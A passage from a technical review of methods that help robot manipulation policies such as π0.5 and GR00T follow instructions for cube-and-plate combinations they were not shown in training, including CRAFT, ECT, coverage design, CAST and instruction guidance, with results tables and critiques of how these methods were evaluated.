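CRAFT also kept success on the demonstrated combinations at 94% or above. On the first benchmark, all three CRAFT models succeeded far more often than the 25% expected from taking the right cube to a random plate.

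Training only small added matrices in π0.5's vision-language model raised success from 8.4% to 46.3%, so full fine-tuning may have erased something useful. The same change did little or nothing for the other two models. Training the robot on separate skills and then commanding them one at a time helped much less than CRAFT, even though the robot no longer had to work out which step came next.

Fully fine-tuned π0.5, given 20 demonstrations of each same-colour combination, succeeded in 9 of 60 attempts at held-out combinations on a real arm. With CRAFT, it succeeded in 43 of 60. Both versions completed 19 of 20 attempts at the demonstrated combinations.

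Yang and colleagues also changed the instruction while keeping the image fixed. In one example, where the robot was placing a cube on the red plate, fully fine-tuned π0.5 predicted largely overlapping movements regardless of which plate the instruction named. After CRAFT, the predicted movements went in separate directions. This suggests that the fully fine-tuned policy was using the scene as a shortcut. When the instruction changed during a real placement, the CRAFT policy redirected the blue cube to the yellow plate. These are individual examples, but they test dependence on the instruction more directly than a success rate does.

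### Reusable skills are not enough

The most informative experiment removes parts of CRAFT while keeping its architecture and ordinary imitation loss. Success on the twelve held-out combinations, in per cent, was:

| Additional losses | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Contrastive | 0.3 | 6.1 |
| Contrastive and L_preserve | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| Contrastive and L_change | 14.7 | 12.1 |
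| Contrastive, L_preserve and L_change | 84.2 | 72.1 |

With the contrastive loss alone, the network learns codes for separate skills that it can reuse across demonstrations. It succeeds on over 97% of demonstrated combinations but almost never completes a held-out one. The codes separate "place on blue" from "place on green", but the network has learned to produce them only for instructions in which the cube and plate are the same color. When it receives "blue cube on green plate", nothing in its training prevents the image of the blue cube from producing the code for the blue plate. Adding counterfactual supervision connects the new instruction to the right code.

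Each counterfactual loss probably fails on its own for a different reason. In the two-step task, L_preserve applies only during picking, because placing is the last step. With L_preserve alone, the network therefore isn't trained to place under a mixed-colour instruction. With L_change alone, every mixed-colour instruction is paired with an image of the robot doing something other than what the instruction now requires. The network could learn to abandon the current movement whenever the colours differ, even if the robot is already reaching for the right cube. Yang and colleagues don't test these explanations.

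They also report no version with both counterfactual losses but without the contrastive loss, so the comparison shows that counterfactual supervision is essential but not how much the contrastive loss adds to it.

### How far the CRAFT results go

The experimenters tested six checkpoints of each model on the held-out combinations and reported the highest success rate, which inflates every method's score. This inflation is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 or 70 points. The reported variation comes from repeated tests of a single trained network, so it doesn't include differences between training runs.

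Increasing the number of skill and state tokens from 64 to 128 lowered success on held-out combinations, while success on demonstrated combinations stayed high. A developer who tests only demonstrated combinations therefore can't tell which version generalizes better.

Another problem is that each cube starts in the same quarter of the table as the plate of its colour. A robot can therefore complete the training tasks by putting the named cube on the nearest plate, without using the plate word. Every held-out combination also requires the robot to carry a cube into another quarter, which it never did in training, and this unfamiliar movement may cause some of the ordinary models' failures.

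The plates also never move in the simulated benchmarks, so a policy could succeed by learning that "green plate" means a particular place on the table, which is an instruction shortcut. CRAFT's high scores show that the plate named in the instruction now influences the destination, but only a test with rearranged plates would show whether the robot finds the plate by looking.

Success also varies widely between combinations. π0.5 put the red cube on the green plate in 90.7% of attempts and GR00T N1.7 in 30.7%. Putting the blue cube on the green plate was among the worst combinations for all three models. In the button task, GR00T N1.7 succeeded mainly on the two of the six combinations in which the plate and button share a colour and only the cube differs. The plate and button always shared a colour in the demonstrations, so the model mostly learned to change the cube while keeping a familiar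 pairing of plate and button.

Finally, CRAFT assumes a fixed order of operations, so it can't handle a set of instructions in which only some require the robot to open a drawer before picking up a cube.

### The same instruction in a different scene

Chen and colleagues' own remedy, Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT), keeps the instruction fixed and changes the scene. They mirror the objects and the recorded gripper path in a LIBERO demonstration, have a controller follow the mirrored path in the simulator, and keep the result only if it completes the task. The training data then contains two demonstrations of the same instruction that require different movements.

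An additional step puts each demonstration and its mirrored counterpart in the same training update and adds their ordinary losses:

L_ECT = L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′)

A counterfactual scene is useful only if the policy can see which action it requires. In the first attempt, mirroring the Object scenes from front to back cut success on the unaltered tasks from 94% to 24%. The most prominent objects stayed in similar regions of the camera image, so the policy received almost the same image and exactly the same instruction but had to produce different movements. Mirroring from left to right kept success on the unaltered tasks at 93%, and adding a shift to the front-to-back mirror brought it to 97%.

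In the main comparison, π0.5 trained on all four LIBERO suites with its language model frozen. The table gives success in per cent when the objects had swapped positions, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 52.7 | 38.3 | 41.3 | 12.7 | 36 |
| With added scenes | 72.1 | 71.1 | 51.8 | 29.5 | 56 |
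| With added scenes in paired updates | 74.4 | 70.8 | 55.5 | 34.7 | 59 |

Most of the improvement comes from the new data. On tasks with changed instructions, average success rose from 21% to 28% with the full method, and to 30% with the added scenes alone.

The improvements depended on what the added scenes varied. In the Spatial suite, when the instruction named a new destination, the original π0.5 still completed the old placement in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 3 of 30 for a model trained with ECT. When the instruction named a new object, both models usually still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction in training names the same bowl, so adding scenes that mirror its position doesn't require the policy to use the object word.

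Chen and colleagues trained each model on 400 demonstrations with a real arm. One model was trained on 100 demonstrations of each of four objects in a single layout, and the others on 25 of each object in each of four layouts. With the objects and the box in new positions, the single-layout model succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts. Varying the layouts raised this to 30 of 40, and adding paired updates raised it to 35 of 40. Success in the original layout fell from 40 of 40 to 37 of 40.

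Pairing can also make better use of existing scenes. CALVIN, another robot benchmark, contains demonstrations of the same instruction with a drawer, switch or button in different places. Grouping these demonstrations in the same training updates raised the rate of completing five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%, with one training run per method.

These tests mostly require the robot to find familiar objects in new places. In the real-arm tests, every object goes into the same box, so they don't hold out any pairing of object and destination. ECT provides good evidence that varied scenes weaken the instruction shortcut, but much less evidence about goals that combine familiar attributes in a new way.

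### Choosing which combinations to demonstrate

A much simpler remedy for diagonal training is to demonstrate a few more combinations. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, compared several patterns of coverage. "L" changes one factor at a time from a fixed starting point, while "Stair" changes the factors in turn and keeps each new value. On the cube grid, these patterns would look like this:

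```
               L               Stair
plate:         R  G  B  Y      R  G  B  Y
red cube       x  x  x  x      x  x  .  .
green cube     x  .  .  .      .  x  x  .
blue cube      x  .  .  .      .  .  x  x
yellow cube    x  .  .  .      .  .  .  x
```

L and Stair each contain seven combinations. L is a row plus a column, and Stair is the diagonal plus the three combinations that connect the diagonal ones, so each determines an additive rule.

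Gao and colleagues tested factors such as the table's texture, the camera's position and the object's position. With ten values for each of two factors, Stair, L and even Diagonal often succeeded almost as often as full coverage, with about 20 scene changes instead of 100. Diagonal coverage works here because the robot can do the task while ignoring many of these factors, such as the table's texture, whereas it can't ignore the plate word. With five factors, only Stair clearly beat choosing combinations at random.

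A real robot arm had to put a fork into a container. When trained with L coverage and BridgeData V2, a large existing robot dataset, it succeeded in 59 of 90 new pairings. It succeeded in 28 with L coverage but without BridgeData V2, and in 22 with BridgeData V2 but no variation in the new demonstrations. The arm succeeded in 8 of 9 new pairings of fork type and container type, but only 2 of 9 new pairings of fork position and table height, perhaps because these require an entirely new grasp. In two new kitchens, it succeeded 31 of 40 times with Stair, 24 with L, and 1 without variation.

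These results support varied coverage, but the task was always to put a fork into a container, so they don't show how well a robot would choose between four cubes and four plates after training on seven combinations. Yang and colleagues compare CRAFT only with methods trained on the same diagonal, so we don't know how much of CRAFT's gain could have come from adding the three extra combinations.

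Large robot datasets can have gaps like the diagonal's because different groups collect them in different places. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on such a dataset to "put the spoon on the towel". All three picked up a Coke can instead. The spoon and can tasks came from different parts of the dataset.

Fine-tuning π0 on one object seen from camera A and another seen from camera B reproduced the problem. From camera A, the robot fetched the first object even when the instruction named the second. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both cameras raised success on the untrained pairings (the first object from camera B and the second from camera A) from 0.20 to 0.75, and the robot stopped fetching the wrong object. In graph terms, the third object connects the two cameras.

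Xing and colleagues measure the link between a relevant factor u, such as the object, and an irrelevant one v, such as the camera, with

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

which is 1 when each factor determines the other and 0 when they are independent. With one object per camera, Ī is 1. If the third object supplies half the demonstrations from each camera, I(u, v) is 0.5 bits, the entropies are 1.5 and 1 bits, and Ī falls to 0.4. The cameras still give some information about the object, so removing the shortcut did not require perfectly balanced data.

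More variety in the training data can also make generalization worse. When the researchers increased the number of camera viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, one model's success on new pairings fell to zero. The extra viewpoints identified each task more precisely but did not link different tasks.

### Generating new instructions and movements

Collecting more demonstrations takes human time. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead generates counterfactual pairs of tasks and movements from existing recordings. Given an image, a vision-language model proposes another task that would be possible in that scene and a simple command such as "turn left" or "move the corn to the plate". A separate policy, trained to follow simple commands, then generates the next few movements.

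*LangForce* sets an upper limit on how much the instruction ℓ can reveal about the action a once the observation o is known. Glossop and colleagues argue from a lower limit. If c is the simple command, then

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o)

With four equally common commands, each determined by its instruction, the right side is 2 bits.

On 27 navigation tasks, training with the generated pairs raised success by 27%. This apparently means percentage points, since Glossop and colleagues also describe the gain as roughly a doubling. A robot arm's success also doubled when the table held distracting objects, but changed little when it didn't. This is expected if the benefit comes from using the instruction, because without distractors the robot can infer the task from the image alone.

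The method has two weaknesses for held-out combinations. Judges rated only about 70% of a sample of the generated navigation instructions as correct. The second policy must also already be able to "move the corn to the plate" from the given image, which is the pairing missing from the data. CRAFT needs only a demonstration of the plate with some other object.

CAST also generates no images of what happens after the robot departs from the recorded path. Its training covers only the start of the new task, and the policy has to complete the rest using what it learned from images recorded during other tasks. Glossop and colleagues think this gap may partly explain why, in navigation, the robot often failed to resume its task after avoiding a person.

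### Strengthening the instruction

The cheapest option leaves the original policy unchanged. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, run the policy with and without its instruction and amplify the difference:

a_CAG = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

Suppose that negative values move the arm towards the blue plate and positive values move it towards the green plate. If the policy predicts −3 without the instruction and −1 with it, then ω = 3 gives −3 + 3 × 2 = 3, and the arm moves towards the green plate. If both predictions are −3, the result is −3 for every ω.

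Yang and colleagues' results fit this limitation. After LoRA training, when the instruction already had some effect, guidance raised π0.5's success rate on the cube task from 46.3% to 66.5%. After full fine-tuning, when predictions barely changed if the plate word in the instruction changed, the best guidance setting raised success only from 8.4% to 16.2%. With π0, the success rate under guidance never exceeded 7%, and strong guidance worsened performance on the demonstrated tasks.

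Fang and colleagues tested their method on LIBERO-CF, which gives the robot other feasible tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes. Guidance without extra training raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2% to 16.8%. Training a separate vision-only model to supply a_without raised it to 21.7%, but roughly doubled memory use and made each decision take 1.7 times as long. With this version, the robot touched the right object in 46.3% of attempts, so many of its failures came after it had reached the object.

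A small experiment on a real arm compares guidance with extra data directly. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each common task and zero, one or two of each alternative. Adding up the four alternative tasks they report gives these successes out of 40 attempts:

| Demonstrations of each alternative task | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
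| 2 | 22 | 30 |

Two demonstrations per task helped more than guidance alone, and combining the two helped most. Without demonstrations, all eight successes with guidance were on one task, putting a cup on a plate, and the other three tasks had none. Once a robot has seen even one demonstration of a task, success on it no longer measures generalization to a held-out goal, but recording two demonstrations may be easier for someone who needs the robot to do that task.
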